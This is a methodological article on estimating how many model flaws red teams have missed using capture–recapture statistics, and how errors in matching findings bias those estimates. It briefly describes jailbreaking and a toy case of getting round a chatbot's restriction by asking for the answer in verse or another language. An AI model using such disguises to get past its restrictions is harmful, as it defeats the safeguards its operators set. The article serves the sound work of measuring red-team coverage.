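# How matching errors between red-team findings bias estimates of undiscovered flaws

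## Estimating unseen flaws from what independent red teams both find

Red teaming is attacking a system on purpose to find out how it fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an AI red team as a group of evaluators who search a model for vulnerabilities, limitations and ways to misuse it. Part of that work is jailbreaking, which means writing inputs that get round a model's safety restrictions so that it gives an output it should refuse to give. The red team produces a list of findings, each reporting that the model failed in a stated way, usually with the prompt and output attached.

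A red team's list of findings does not show how many flaws the team missed, so a short list is weak evidence that a model is safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that bugs often evade detection, particularly when red teams have limited access or resources, and that results vary with the team's composition, instructions and tools, and with the number of attack rounds. A developer deciding whether to release a model would want an estimate of how many flaws remain undiscovered.

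Capture–recapture is a way to estimate how many flaws neither red team has found. Biologists use it to count animals that they can't see all at once. They catch some frogs in a pond, band them, release them, and make a second catch a week later. The larger the share of the second catch that already wears bands, the fewer frogs in the pond remain uncaught. With two red teams, the first team's list stands in for the banded frogs and the second team's list for the second catch. The method counts flaws, which are the underlying weaknesses that one or more findings reveal, and the overlap is the number of flaws that both teams found.

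### The two-team estimate

Suppose team A finds 40 flaws in a model, team B finds 30, and 12 flaws are on both lists. Team A therefore found 12 of B's 30 flaws, or 40%. If B's list is a fair sample of all the flaws in the model, A must have found about 40% of the unknown total, $N$. Since A found 40 flaws, $N$ is about 100. Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 flaws, which leaves about 42 undiscovered.

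In symbols, with $n_A$ and $n_B$ for the two counts and $m$ for the overlap:

$$\frac{n_A}{N} \approx \frac{m}{n_B} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat{N} = \frac{n_A\, n_B}{m} = \frac{40 \times 30}{12} = 100$$

This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, which *Bias correction in multiple-systems estimation* (2023) traces to Petersen in 1896 and Lincoln in 1930. The paper also derives it in a way that shows more clearly where the estimate of unseen flaws comes from. Among the flaws that B found, A found 12 and missed 18. If the two searches are independent, A's hits and misses should be in the same ratio among the flaws that B did not find. A found 28 of those, so the estimated number that both teams missed is 28 × 18 / 12 = 42. This estimate depends heavily on the 12 matches in the denominator.

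Twelve is not many, and with small overlaps the plain formula tends to come out too high. With no overlap at all it has no value, since it divides by zero. Chapman's version adds one to each count and takes one off at the end:

$$\hat{N}_{C} = \frac{(n_A+1)(n_B+1)}{m+1} - 1 = \frac{41 \times 31}{13} - 1 \approx 96.8$$

That puts the unseen flaws at about 39 instead of 42. The gap widens as the overlap shrinks. Geer (2015), in *For Good Measure*, a column on security metrics, gives an example in which 41 frogs are banded and a second catch of 62 frogs includes six with bands. The plain formula yields an estimate of about 424 frogs, and Chapman's yields 377.

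Chapman's formula gives an estimate even when the data can't support one. *Context Engineering* (2026), a practitioner's preprint, applied it to defects that two AI tools had reported when reviewing the same work. One tool found nothing and the other found 12, so the formula estimated a total of 12, which would mean that no defects remained undiscovered. But the formula always returns the other count when one count is zero, even though a search that finds nothing gives no information about what the other search missed.

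### What the estimate assumes

The step from "40% of B's list" to "40% of everything" needs four assumptions.

- **A fixed population.** The flaws that A searched for are the same ones that B searched for. If the developer patches the model between the two searches, or swaps in a new version, they aren't.
- **Independent searches.** The fact that A found a flaw makes B neither more nor less likely to find it. Two teams that start from the same published list of jailbreaks will overlap too much, and the estimate will be too low. Two teams that agree to divide up the territory will overlap too little.
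- **Equal chances.** A given team is as likely to find any one flaw as any other.
- **Correct matching.** The overlap contains every flaw that both teams found, once each, and nothing else.

The equal-chances assumption is almost certainly false for AI models, and this can make the estimate too low. In an invented example, a model has 50 easy flaws and 50 hard ones. Each team has a 0.6 probability of finding any given easy flaw and a 0.1 probability of finding any given hard one. On average, each team finds 35 flaws and both teams find the same 18.5, nearly all of them easy. The resulting estimate is about 66 flaws, but the model has 100.

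Software engineers have studied unequal chances of detection for decades. Geer recounts how Vander Wiel and Votta, in 1993, simulated design reviews in which some faults were easier to find than others and reviewers differed in skill. They advised grouping faults of similar difficulty and making a separate estimate for each group, as long as more than one reviewer had found some of the faults in it. In 2004, Petersson and colleagues reviewed the following decade of work and sorted the models by whether faults vary, reviewers vary, both or neither. All of this work concerns the chances of detection. Geer's list of the assumptions behind frog counting covers behaviour, mixing, equal chances, speed and a stable population, but not reading the bands correctly. A band on a frog's leg is hard to misread, but it is easier to misjudge whether two teams have found the same flaw. The assumption at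 issue here is that flaws are matched correctly.

### Why a flaw is harder to recognise than a frog

Capture–recapture assumes that each individual has a unique mark, which the researcher either attaches or notes at the first capture. Schofield and Bonner (2015) state the assumption in roughly this form in *Connecting the Latent Multinomial*. Attaching a numbered band to a frog gives it an identity. When researchers instead have to identify an animal from a photograph, or from DNA in hair or dung, they can get the identity wrong. Schofield and Bonner list such studies as prone to identification errors, along with studies of people that match records by name, birth date or medical record number.

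Flaws belong in this second group because nobody can tag a weakness in a model. A red team hands over the traces of a discovery (a prompt, an output, perhaps a note on why the attack worked). Somebody then has to infer from the traces of two discoveries whether both came from the same weakness. The matching rule is the stated test for deciding this.

The number of findings is not a reliable measure of the number of flaws. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a method for scoring how well models resist attack, corrects for jailbreak candidates that are only wrappers around the same idea. It breaks each candidate into basic components, drops the components that all candidates share, and measures the similarity of two candidates as the number of components they have in common divided by the number that appear in either. It then uses these similarities to compute an effective number of distinct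 candidates. Ten equally weighted candidates with nothing in common count as ten. If they instead fall into two sets of five, identical within a set and unrelated across sets, they count as two. Because this correction uses degrees of similarity, it doesn't require a yes-or-no decision about whether two candidates are the same, but capture–recapture does, because it relies on a count of the flaws that both teams found.

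Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues that the fish-in-a-lake calculation does not work for fuzzing, a common kind of search that runs a program repeatedly on generated, often malformed, inputs to see what makes it crash. One reason is that the captures are not statistically independent. Another is that it is not obvious when two crashing test cases are the same vulnerability. The usual answer is that they are the same if one fix would remove both. Spring replies that this leaves a similar problem, since someone must then decide whether changes to several lines of code are one fix or two. Deciding whether two findings are the same flaw looks at least as hard for a language model, because a round of further training can stop many unrelated jailbreaks at once, and it is hard to say how many fixes that was.

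### Choosing the unit and making errors about it

Spring's objection combines two problems that are better treated separately. The first is deciding what counts as one flaw. "The model obeys harmful requests in verse" could be counted as a single flaw, or as one flaw for sonnets and another for limericks. No fact about the model settles this, so it has to be decided, and different decisions give different totals without anyone having made a mistake.

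*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) doesn't study jailbreaks, but it shows how much an estimated total can depend on what counts as one type. It sorts short units of text from language-model tasks into types by how many words they share, then estimates how many types there are in all. When two units had to share at least half of their combined vocabulary to count as one type, nearly every unit was its own type and the total looked unbounded. With the threshold at a quarter, the same data gave finite totals, from about 191 types on one benchmark to about 550 on another. (These figures come from the Chao estimator, which adds to the number of types seen a term computed from how many were seen once and how many were seen twice.) Likewise, the number of flaws left can't be estimated until someone defines what counts as one flaw. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026)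 similarly argues that comparing attack success rates, the share of attack attempts that work, means little unless they are valid measurements of the quantity the claim is about.

The options for what to count as one flaw are fairly well known. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible rules for when a failure is new: it falls in a category of a fixed taxonomy that testing has not yet hit, the mitigations already in place would not stop it, or it is not similar enough to any earlier failure. The paper leaves the choice to the developer and mainly requires that a longer history never turn a familiar failure back into a new one. The mitigation rule suits an ongoing test better than comparing two teams' lists, because whether a failure is new can depend on which fixes the developer made first.

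The second problem is that, even after the unit is settled, a reviewer or program sometimes misapplies the matching rule to real findings. *Articulation Upper Bounds* also has an example of this. Sorting by shared words separates paraphrases that sorting by meaning would group together, which inflates the number of singletons, the types recorded exactly once. Each separated paraphrase is an error only if the intended unit is a meaning rather than a wording.

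### Splitting, merging and shifting

For example, a bookshop's chatbot might be instructed not to give away the endings of detective novels. Its flaws could be counted by the kind of disguise that gets a forbidden request through, with all verse forms counting as one disguise and all foreign languages as another.

A **splitting error** treats findings of one flaw as findings of two or more. Suppose team A gets the ending by asking for a limerick, and team B gets it by asking for a haiku. Both used verse, but the reviewer files two flaws because the words differ. One of the two records then describes a flaw that does not exist. In wildlife studies, Schofield and Bonner call such a record a ghost. In one of their examples, researchers catch an animal on four of five occasions and misidentify it on two of them, so their data contain three animals: the real one, seen twice, and two ghosts, seen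 once each. When the split findings come from different teams, as with the limerick and the haiku, the error also causes a missed match, a pair that should be in the overlap but isn't. A reviewer can also split two findings from the same team, which makes that team's count too high.

A **merging error** treats findings of different flaws as findings of one. Team A asks for a limerick, and team B asks for the ending in Welsh. Both outputs name the gardener as the murderer, and a reviewer who compares only the outputs files a single flaw. The pair is a false match: the overlap gains a flaw that the teams did not both find. (Had the unit been the secret that leaked, and not the disguise, the reviewer would have been right.)

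A **shifting error** assigns a finding to the wrong existing flaw. Schofield and Bonner treat this as a more complicated kind of misidentification, in which one marked animal is mistaken for another. Suppose team A's list includes both the limerick and the Welsh translation, and team B asks for an English poem in the manner of a Welsh bard. B's finding belongs with A's limerick because both are verse, but the reviewer notices the word "Welsh" and pairs it with A's translation. This misses a true match and adds a false one, so the overlap count may be correct even though it includes the wrong flaw.

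Because the overlap is the denominator, missed matches push the estimate up and false matches pull it down.

### Earlier proposals to count undiscovered vulnerabilities

The idea of estimating the number of unknown security holes with the methods used to count frogs is at least a decade old. Geer took it up to help answer Bruce Schneier's question of whether software vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Fixing one vulnerability is real progress if a product has six, but makes no measurable difference if it has six thousand. Geer proposed running three or more independent penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) on the same target, and said he knew of nobody who had tried these techniques on undiscovered vulnerabilities as such.

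Geer also considered a method that doesn't require finding anything twice. Biologists catch and remove frogs, then hunt again for the same length of time and see how far the catch has dropped. If each hunt takes the same fraction of the frogs present, catches of 78 and then 57 imply about 290 frogs at the start. For software, issued patches might serve as the removals. But Geer noted that one apparent patch may fix several flaws. Counting patches could therefore merge distinct flaws, so this method still requires telling flaws apart.

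*Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) surveys this line of work and describes a variant in which a code review team finds vulnerabilities, leaves them unfixed, and waits to see whether the quality-assurance team finds them again. Another approach is to plant flaws and measure how many the testers catch, which is attractive here because whoever plants a flaw knows what it is. The survey adds that an estimate is of doubtful value if developers change the code quickly. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) borrowed more broadly from ecology and treated software testing as the discovery of species. More recently, HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, an undated post on the security company's blog, raised Geer's question again, now that AI systems do the searching.

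Spring argues from the theory of computation that any modern deployed software always has more vulnerabilities to find, in which case there is no finite $N$ to estimate. Part of his case is that even a modest isolated program has far too many possible states for anyone to check. But he grants that one vulnerability usually covers a whole set of equivalent states, so the number of vulnerabilities depends on how coarsely one groups the states. A fixed taxonomy of 200 failure types makes the population finite, but the estimate then concerns the taxonomy's categories and not every distinct way of breaking the system.

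Even less has been published on jailbreaks. Nine searches on 4 December 2026, seven of a preprint archive and two of the wider web, found no published capture–recapture count. The closest work, by Li and colleagues, bounds the probability that the next session with an AI system produces a failure of a kind not yet seen. This differs from the number of such kinds, because a thousand unseen flaws can together be less likely to appear than a single common one. Li and colleagues also extend their method to cheap, imperfect labels of whether an output is a failure, such as another language model's judgement.

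## The arithmetic of split and merged findings

In the earlier example, team A found 40 flaws, team B found 30, and 12 were on both lists, which gave an estimate of 100. We now assume that the model really has 100 flaws, so any other estimate must come from matching errors. All flaw counts here and below are invented, and figures from real data are given with their source.

### Missed and false matches between two teams

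A wrong decision about whether two entries are the same flaw doesn't make either team's list longer or shorter. It only changes the overlap. Račinskij (2020), in *Naive linkage error corrected dual system estimation*, writes the observed overlap $m^*$ as the true overlap $m$, minus the missed matches, plus the false ones. The whole error therefore sits in the denominator:

$$\hat{N}^* = \frac{n_A\, n_B}{m^*}, \qquad m^* = m - \text{missed} + \text{false}$$

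If the reviewer misses a share $e$ of the true matches and makes no false ones, then $m^* = (1-e)\,m$, and the estimate becomes

$$\hat{N}^* = \frac{n_A\, n_B}{(1-e)\,m} = \frac{\hat{N}}{1-e}$$

Missing three of the 12 matches makes $e$ equal to 0.25, so the estimate rises from 100 to 1,200 / 9 ≈ 133. Three false matches instead raise the overlap from 12 to 15 and lower the estimate to 1,200 / 15 = 80.

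Matching errors change the estimate of undiscovered flaws by a larger percentage than they change the estimated total. With three missed matches, the two lists seem to contain 40 + 30 − 9 = 61 distinct flaws, which leaves 133 − 61 = 72 undiscovered instead of 42. That estimate is more than 70% too high, while the total is one third too high. With three false matches, the lists seem to contain 55 distinct flaws, which leaves 25 undiscovered.

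Missed matches raise the estimate more than the same number of false matches lowers it, because the overlap is a divisor. If the true overlap is 12, missing three matches raises the estimate by a third, while adding three false ones lowers it by a fifth. The gap grows with the number of errors: six missed matches raise an estimate of 100 to 200, and six false ones lower it to 67. Errors that average out in the overlap therefore don't average out in the estimate. A reviewer who is equally likely to count three matches too few or three too many will produce an average estimate of about 107.

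Chapman's version of the formula doesn't help much here, because it corrects for small overlaps rather than miscounted ones. It gives about 126 with the missed matches and 78 with the false ones, compared with 97 with perfect matching.

Missed matches are also harder to catch than false ones. *False Discovery estimation in Record Linkage* (2025), a paper on linking records of the same person across databases, calls missed links particularly difficult to detect and false links more feasible to estimate. In the example, a reviewer who has declared nine matches can recheck all nine, but would have to search the 1,191 unlinked pairs to find the three missed matches.

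Health records give an idea of how large $e$ can get under a strict matching rule. *Probabilistic linkage of multiple data sources for estimating prevalence* linked English records of problem drug users in community treatment to prison records and found 17,544 matches, of which 13,731 (78.3%) were exact. If the other matches are genuine, accepting only exact matches would raise a simple two-list estimate by 28%.

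A much smaller matching error had a visible effect on the 2000 US census. The Census Bureau checked the census with a separate survey, matching the people in the survey to census records. Specialists then repeated the matching from scratch in about a fifth of the sampled areas. *Accuracy and Coverage Evaluation Matching Error* (Bean, 2001) reports an original match rate of 91.87% and a corrected rate of 92.00%. That difference alone had raised the national population estimate by 385,152 people. The specialists found 319 missed matches and only 80 false ones, so the errors had not cancelled. The bias was only about 0.14% of the population, but the survey and the census overlapped almost completely, which two red teams can't expect of their findings.

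### Why high pairwise accuracy is not enough

To find the overlap, a reviewer or program must in principle compare each of A's 40 flaws with each of B's 30, which makes 1,200 pairs. Only 12 of these are true matches. Suppose the matching rule finds all 12 and wrongly links only 0.5% of the other 1,188 pairs. It is then right about 99.5% of the time, but it adds about six false matches. These raise the measured overlap to 18 and lower the estimated total number of flaws to 67. The estimated number of unseen flaws falls from 42 to about 15.

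*Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu, 2024) gives the standard measures of linkage error. Recall is the share of true matches that the rule links. Precision is the share of linked pairs that are true matches. The false-positive rate is the share of non-matching pairs that the rule links. In the example, recall is perfect and the false-positive rate is only 0.5%, but precision is 12 out of 18, or 67%. Precision and recall together determine the bias, because the observed overlap is the true overlap times recall divided by precision.

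The problem gets worse as the number of flaws grows. If the true overlap is exactly $n_A n_B / N$, the two lists form $Nm$ pairs, of which $m$ are true matches and $(N-1)m$ are not. With a miss rate $e$ and a false-positive rate $f$ per pair, the observed overlap is $(1-e)m + f(N-1)m$, and so

$$\hat{N}^* = \frac{N}{(1-e) + f\,(N-1)}$$

With $e = 0$ and $f = 0.005$, the estimate for a model with 100 flaws is 67, as before. It rises to 167 for a model with 1,000 flaws and 196 for one with 10,000, but it can never exceed $1/f$, or 200. If the teams found 400 and 300 of 1,000 flaws, they would have found 580 distinct flaws between them, more than three times the estimated total of 167.

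This calculation holds the pairwise error rate fixed as the lists grow, which is too pessimistic for some kinds of record. Dasylva and colleagues assume that the expected number of false links per record stays below a fixed limit however large the population, so the rate per pair must fall as the population grows. That is reasonable when each record has enough detail to identify one person, but it's less clear that a jailbreak report has enough detail to identify one flaw. A rule such as "both prompts use role-play" will link a roughly constant share of unrelated pairs no matter how many reports there are.

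The effect of an error rate also depends on its denominator. Račinskij uses a model from Ding and Fienberg's *Dual system estimation of census undercount in the presence of matching error* (1994), which applies the false-link rate to each record without a true partner. Team A has 28 such flaws, so a rate of 0.5% per record would give about one seventh of a false match, while 0.5% per pair gives six false matches.

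Tightening the matching rule makes false matches rarer but tends to increase missed matches. *Accurate recapture identification for genetic mark–recapture studies with error-tolerant likelihood-based match calling* describes this trade-off for animals that researchers identify from DNA. Testing more genetic markers makes it less likely that two animals look identical, but every added marker is another chance of a reading error that makes one animal look like two. Requiring red-team findings to match on the prompt, the output and the type of harm would probably involve the same trade-off.

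### One-to-one matching and duplicates

Another way to limit false matches is to let each flaw on one list match at most one flaw on the other. *Linkage Free Dual System Estimation* (2019) mentions forcing one-to-one matches as one of the usual stages of linking two lists.

In the example, suppose the rule scores every pair and the 12 true matches get the highest scores. Once the reviewer has accepted those, A has 28 flaws left and B has 18, so false matches can arise among only 28 × 18 = 504 pairs instead of 1,188. A rate of 0.5% then gives about 2.5 false matches, and the estimate is about 83 instead of 67. The constraint also caps the overlap at the length of the shorter list, so the estimate can't fall below the number of distinct flaws on the two lists. Without the cap, the estimate can fall below that number, as it does in the example with 1,000 flaws.

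However, one-to-one matching does not prevent false matches between the leftover records. Dasylva and colleagues point out that it also makes the error rates harder to model, because whether two records are linked then depends on the other records.

The constraint requires each team's list to contain each flaw only once. Suppose team A's reviewer splits some findings, so that A's 40 flaws become 50 entries. The ten extra entries have no match on B's list, and the estimate becomes 50 × 30 / 12 = 125. This is too high by a factor of 1 / 0.8, where 0.8 is the share of A's entries that are real. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* reports the same result for disease registers and credits it to Brenner: if only one of two sources contains false cases, the estimate is too high by the inverse of the share that are real. A misdiagnosed patient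 differs from a duplicate, but neither has a true match in the other source.

*Application of Capture-Recapture Methods for Disease Monitoring* (2018) notes that the method still corrects part of the undercount when there are false matches, but overshoots when matches are missed. In the example with three false matches, the estimate of 80 is too low but still closer to 100 than the 55 flaws that the lists appear to contain.

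### Errors that cancel

One-to-one matching makes a shifting error when it pairs a finding with a high-scoring false partner instead of the true one, as with the poem in the manner of a Welsh bard. The overlap is still 12, so the estimate is still 100.

Lukacs and Burnham (2005) work through a similar case in *Estimating Population Size from DNA-Based Closed Capture–Recapture Data Incorporating Genotyping Error*. Researchers catch 50 animals in each of two samples and find 25 in both, so they estimate 50 × 50 / 25 = 100 animals. They then mistake one animal from the first sample for another that they caught only in the second. If the mistake breaks a true recapture and creates a false one, none of the three counts changes. Lukacs and Burnham conclude that such errors have a trivial effect on the population estimate.

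The cancellation is less reliable for red teams because a team can report the same flaw several times. Suppose both teams found the verse flaw and the Welsh flaw, and the reviewer files B's only verse finding under Welsh, where B already has a finding. B's list shrinks to 29 flaws and the overlap to 11, so the estimate becomes 40 × 29 / 11 ≈ 105.

Separate missed and false matches can also offset each other, but only if there are about as many of one as of the other. Račinskij simulated a population of 1,000 with lists covering 80% and 70% of it. Missing 5% of true matches, with a false-match rate of 2%, raised the estimate by 4.5% on average. When the false-match rate was 8%, the bias fell to 2.2%. The matching with more errors gave the more accurate estimate, so an accurate total is weak evidence that the individual matches are correct.

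### Why confidence intervals miss the bias

A confidence interval around the estimate describes how much the result would vary if the teams searched again under the same conditions. It takes the overlap as correct. The usual approximation for the standard error, which Račinskij also gives, uses only the estimate and the two teams' detection rates, $p_A = n_A/\hat{N}$ and $p_B = n_B/\hat{N}$:

$$\text{SE}(\hat{N}) \approx \sqrt{\hat{N}\,\frac{(1-p_A)(1-p_B)}{p_A\, p_B}}$$

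With lists of 40 and 30, the 95% interval is wide enough to contain the true total despite matching errors. An estimate of 100 has an interval of about 63 to 137. With more data, the interval narrows and can miss the true total. If every count were ten times larger, the teams would find 400 and 300 of 1,000 flaws, with an overlap of 120.

| Matching | Overlap | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
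| Correct | 120 | 1,000 | 884 to 1,116 |
| 30 matches missed | 90 | 1,333 | 1,130 to 1,536 |
| 30 false matches | 150 | 800 | 728 to 872 |

Neither interval with matching errors contains 1,000. The one with false matches is also the narrowest, so a reader who judged the results by their precision would trust it most. Collecting more findings at the same error rates would narrow both intervals without removing the bias.

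Lukacs and Burnham found the same thing in simulated animal surveys. They ran five sampling occasions with 1% to 5% of samples misidentified and fitted models that assumed perfect identification. Well under 95% of the 95% intervals contained the true population. They warn that an error rate of only 1% per sample can cause substantial bias.

### The Chao estimator

The Lincoln–Petersen estimator needs two separate lists. With more teams, or with one large pool of findings, an alternative is the Chao estimator. For $S$ distinct flaws on record, of which $f_1$ are singletons and $f_2$ appear in exactly two findings, the formula is

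$$\hat{N}_{\text{Chao}} = S + \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2}$$

Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, explain that species which are certain to appear in a sample say almost nothing about the ones it missed. Nearly all the information is in the rare ones. The particular form of the term comes from a simple case. If every flaw turns up independently at the same average rate $\lambda$, the expected numbers of flaws found zero, one and two times are in the proportion $1 : \lambda : \lambda^2/2$. Squaring the middle number and dividing by twice the last gives back the first, which is the number never found. If some flaws are easier to find than others, the formula tends to give too low a figure, so Chiu and Chao describe it as a lower bound. (The exact version multiplies the added term by $(n-1)/n$ for $n$ findings, which makes little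 difference in a large sample.)

Suppose the teams have recorded 60 flaws, 20 of them once and 10 twice. The estimate is 60 + 400/20 = 80. The table shows how five errors of different kinds change it.

| What the reviewer does | $S$ | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches everything correctly | 60 | 20 | 10 | 80 |
| Splits one finding off each of five often-seen flaws | 65 | 25 | 10 | 96 |
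| Splits five twice-seen flaws in two | 65 | 30 | 5 | 155 |
| Merges five singletons into often-seen flaws | 55 | 15 | 10 | 66 |
| Merges five pairs of singletons | 55 | 10 | 15 | 58 |

A ghost that comes from an often-seen flaw adds about three to the estimate: one because the ghost is counted as a recorded flaw, and two because the extra singleton raises the estimate of unseen flaws. Splitting a twice-seen flaw raises the estimate much more, because it adds one to $S$, adds two singletons to $f_1$, and subtracts one from $f_2$, which is in the denominator. Each such split raises the estimate by more than the one before, so five of them take it from 80 to 88, 98, 111, 129 and 155. If the reviewer split all ten twice-seen flaws, the formula would divide by zero. The usual substitute for that case, $S + f_1(f_1-1)/2$, gives 850.

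Merging pairs of singletons has the opposite effect. Ten singletons become five flaws that appear to have been found twice each, which makes the sample seem nearly complete. The resulting estimate is 58, below the 60 flaws the teams actually found. The Chao estimator is therefore a dependable lower bound only when the matching is right, because splitting can push it above the true total and merging can push it below the number already found.

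Shifting errors do not change $S$ but can move flaws between the counts. Moving a finding from an often-seen flaw to a singleton makes the singleton twice-seen and lowers the estimate from 80 to 76. Moving a finding from a twice-seen flaw to an often-seen one creates a singleton and raises the estimate from 80 to 84.5. When both kinds of error occur, they tend to offset each other, though not necessarily exactly.

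The bias depends as much on whether the reviewer repeats the same splits as on how many there are. Suppose the reviewer always files haiku attacks separately from other verse, and does this for five often-seen flaws, so that each produces a second entry with at least three findings. $S$ rises to 65, but $f_1$ and $f_2$ don't change, and the estimate is 85. The reviewer is in effect consistently counting in a finer unit. The large overestimates come from inconsistent splits, where a stray finding gets its own entry and no later finding joins it. Models of wildlife errors usually assume this kind. For instance, the model that Schofield and Bonner examine rules out the same misidentification happening twice, so every ghost is a singleton. A program that matches prompts by their wording may well repeat its mistakes more often than a DNA laboratory does. If so, the wildlife results would overstate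 the bias for that program.

### More findings can mean more ghosts

More testing may not improve an estimate if a constant share of findings becomes ghosts, even though it brings the teams closer to having found everything. The teams eventually run out of real flaws to discover, but each new finding can still create a ghost.

Suppose a model has 100 flaws, all equally easy to find, and a reviewer mistakenly files 5% of findings as new flaws. Each mistake creates a different false flaw, so none appears twice. Without errors, the expected counts would give a Chao estimate of 100 at every stage. With the errors, the estimates are as follows.

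| Findings | Real flaws found | Ghosts | Singletons on record | Chao estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61 | 5 | 42 | 116 |
| 200 | 85 | 10 | 38 | 122 |
| 400 | 98 | 20 | 29 | 143 |
| 600 | 100 | 30 | 32 | 223 |

After 600 findings, the teams have found practically every flaw in the model, but the estimate is more than twice the true number. Of the 32 singletons, 30 are false, created when repeat findings of known flaws were counted as new ones. Nearly all the real flaws have now been found three or more times, so few remain in the twice-seen group and the denominator is small as well. If some real flaws were very hard to find, genuine singletons would last longer and the false ones would outnumber them later.

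Chiu and Chao simulated a more realistic version of this, using communities of 2,000 microbial species. They varied how unevenly common the species were and drew samples of 2,000 to 10,000 individuals. In one set of runs, each individual had a 10% chance of being misclassified as a new species. The number of singletons kept rising as the sample grew in these runs, whereas it eventually fell in runs without errors. So a singleton count that keeps rising late in a testing campaign is a warning sign of matching errors, though it could also mean that there are many rare flaws.

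Their real data suggest how bad this can get. The 9,988 sequences in a sample of viral DNA from pig faeces sorted into 8,833 types, of which 8,025 were singletons. The Chao estimate was 62,057 types, but it dropped to 10,261 when Chiu and Chao replaced the singleton count with one inferred from the types seen two, three and four times. Nobody knows the true number, and two other methods gave 1,990 and 846,113 for the same data. The sample is good evidence that singletons can dominate an estimate, but it doesn't show how many of these singletons were errors.

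In practice, false types do not always accumulate as data grow. *Divergence thresholds and divergent biodiversity estimates*, a study that identified zooplankton species from their DNA, found no link between the number of sequences and the number of recorded types after filtering out poor data. It concluded that at least some of the extra types within a species were genuine variants. In a few cases, singletons also revealed species that the analysis had otherwise missed. Deleting singletons would therefore lose real discoveries, presumably including some jailbreaks that only one team has found.

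Errors do most harm when data are scarce, which seems to contradict the growth of ghosts with effort. Johansson, Samelius and colleagues (2020), in *Identification errors in camera-trap studies result in systematic population overestimation*, simulated surveys of 16 animals and found that one splitting error added one to eight animals to the estimate. The effect was largest with few sampling occasions and low chances of capture. The two-team formula behaves the same way. If two teams find 20 and 15 of 100 flaws and share three, missing one match raises the estimate from 100 to 150. If they find 80 and 60 and share 48, missing one match raises it only to 102.

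Both results are right, because Johansson and colleagues held the number of errors at one, while the table above holds the error rate at 5%. At a fixed rate, more findings bring more errors, though each error at first distorts the estimate less. In the table, each ghost adds about three flaws to the estimate after 100 findings and about two after 400, but the number of ghosts quadruples over that range. By 600 findings, each ghost adds about four, because the Chao estimator relies on flaws seen twice, and those have become scarce again despite the larger pool of findings.

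The two-team estimate doesn't deteriorate in this way, but it doesn't improve either. If the reviewer misses a quarter of the true matches, the estimate is a third too high however many flaws the teams find. Suppose the teams find 90 and 80 of the 100 flaws, with a true overlap of 72. Together they have found 98, so two remain. With a quarter of the matches missed, the overlap falls to 54 and the teams appear to have found 116 distinct flaws. The estimated total is 133, so about 17 flaws appear to be undiscovered.

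## Wildlife studies that measured identification error

The examples so far used invented error rates. Measuring how often people misjudge identity requires comparing their judgements with the animals' true identities. Researchers usually don't know these for wild animals, so they can test people on zoo animals, whose identities are known.

### An experiment with 16 known snow leopards

Every snow leopard has its own pattern of spots, so biologists count the animals by setting up automatic cameras beside trails and sorting the photographs by individual. To measure how well people do the sorting, Johansson and colleagues put cameras in snow leopard enclosures at seven zoos in Finland, Sweden and Germany. Each enclosure held only one cat while its camera was running, so the researchers knew which animal every photograph showed.

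The researchers used these photographs to make 40 capture events, each a series of three to eleven pictures of one cat. Each of the 16 cats appeared in one to five events, as it might in a survey with five sampling occasions. The researchers chose only events that showed a cat's right side clearly enough to identify it, and they blurred the backgrounds so that the scenery gave no clues. Eight observers then independently sorted the events by cat. Four were experts who had identified snow leopards from such photographs before, and three of those had published population estimates from camera surveys. The other four were familiar with captive snow leopards but had never done this kind of sorting. Observers could set aside an event if they couldn't decide.

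The observers misclassified 12.5% of events. Splitting was three times as common as merging, at 11.1% against 3.7%. (These add up to more than 12.5% because a shifting error counts as both.)

Johansson and colleagues then fed each observer's sorting into standard capture–recapture software. With perfect sorting, the software gives an estimate of 16.6 cats.

| Observer | Events set aside | Ghosts created | Real cats lost | Cats listed | Estimate | Bias |
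|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (non-expert) | 4 | 5 | 3 | 18 | 20.3 | +27% |
| 2 (non-expert) | 12 | 2 | 3 | 15 | 23.9 | +49% |
| 3 (non-expert) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 18 | 21.0 | +31% |
| 4 (non-expert) | 1 | 4 | 0 | 20 | 22.8 | +42% |
| 5 (expert) | 4 | 3 | 1 | 18 | 23.5 | +47% |
| 6 (expert) | 1 | 4 | 0 | 20 | 22.8 | +42% |
| 7 (expert) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 15 | 16.1 | +1% |
| 8 (expert) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 18 | 23.2 | +45% |

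The estimates were too high by 35% on average, ranging from under 1% to 49%. Johansson and colleagues write that all the observers recorded more animals than the true record contains, but in their own figures Observer 7 created no ghosts, missed one cat, and came very close to the right total.

Experts misclassified 9.9% of events and non-experts 14.6%, but their estimates were too high by similar amounts, 33% and 37% on average. The experts' advantage was mostly that they rarely made shifting errors, which have little effect on the estimate. They wrongly split off new cats nearly as often as the non-experts did (7.8% of events against 9.8%). Observer 1, a non-expert, made the most errors but produced the second most accurate of the eight estimates. Five of this observer's eleven errors were shifts, and two real cats were merged into other cats' entries, which offset some of the ghost cats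 created by splitting. The comparison between experts and non-experts is rough, with four people in each group, but it suggests that an experienced reviewer can make fewer errors than an inexperienced one and still have about the same bias.

### How four ghosts added six cats

Observers 6 and 7 were both experts, and their records show where the extra animals came from. The table gives the number of cats in each record, grouped by how many times each cat appears.

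| Record | Five times | Four times | Three times | Twice | Once | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 16.6 |
| Observer 6 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 22.8 |
| Observer 7 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 16.1 |

Observer 6 made four splitting errors, each of which moved an event from a known cat to a new, nonexistent one. The number of singletons, or cats recorded only once, rose from four to nine. The four nonexistent cats raised the estimate by six because they also made the survey look less thorough than it was.

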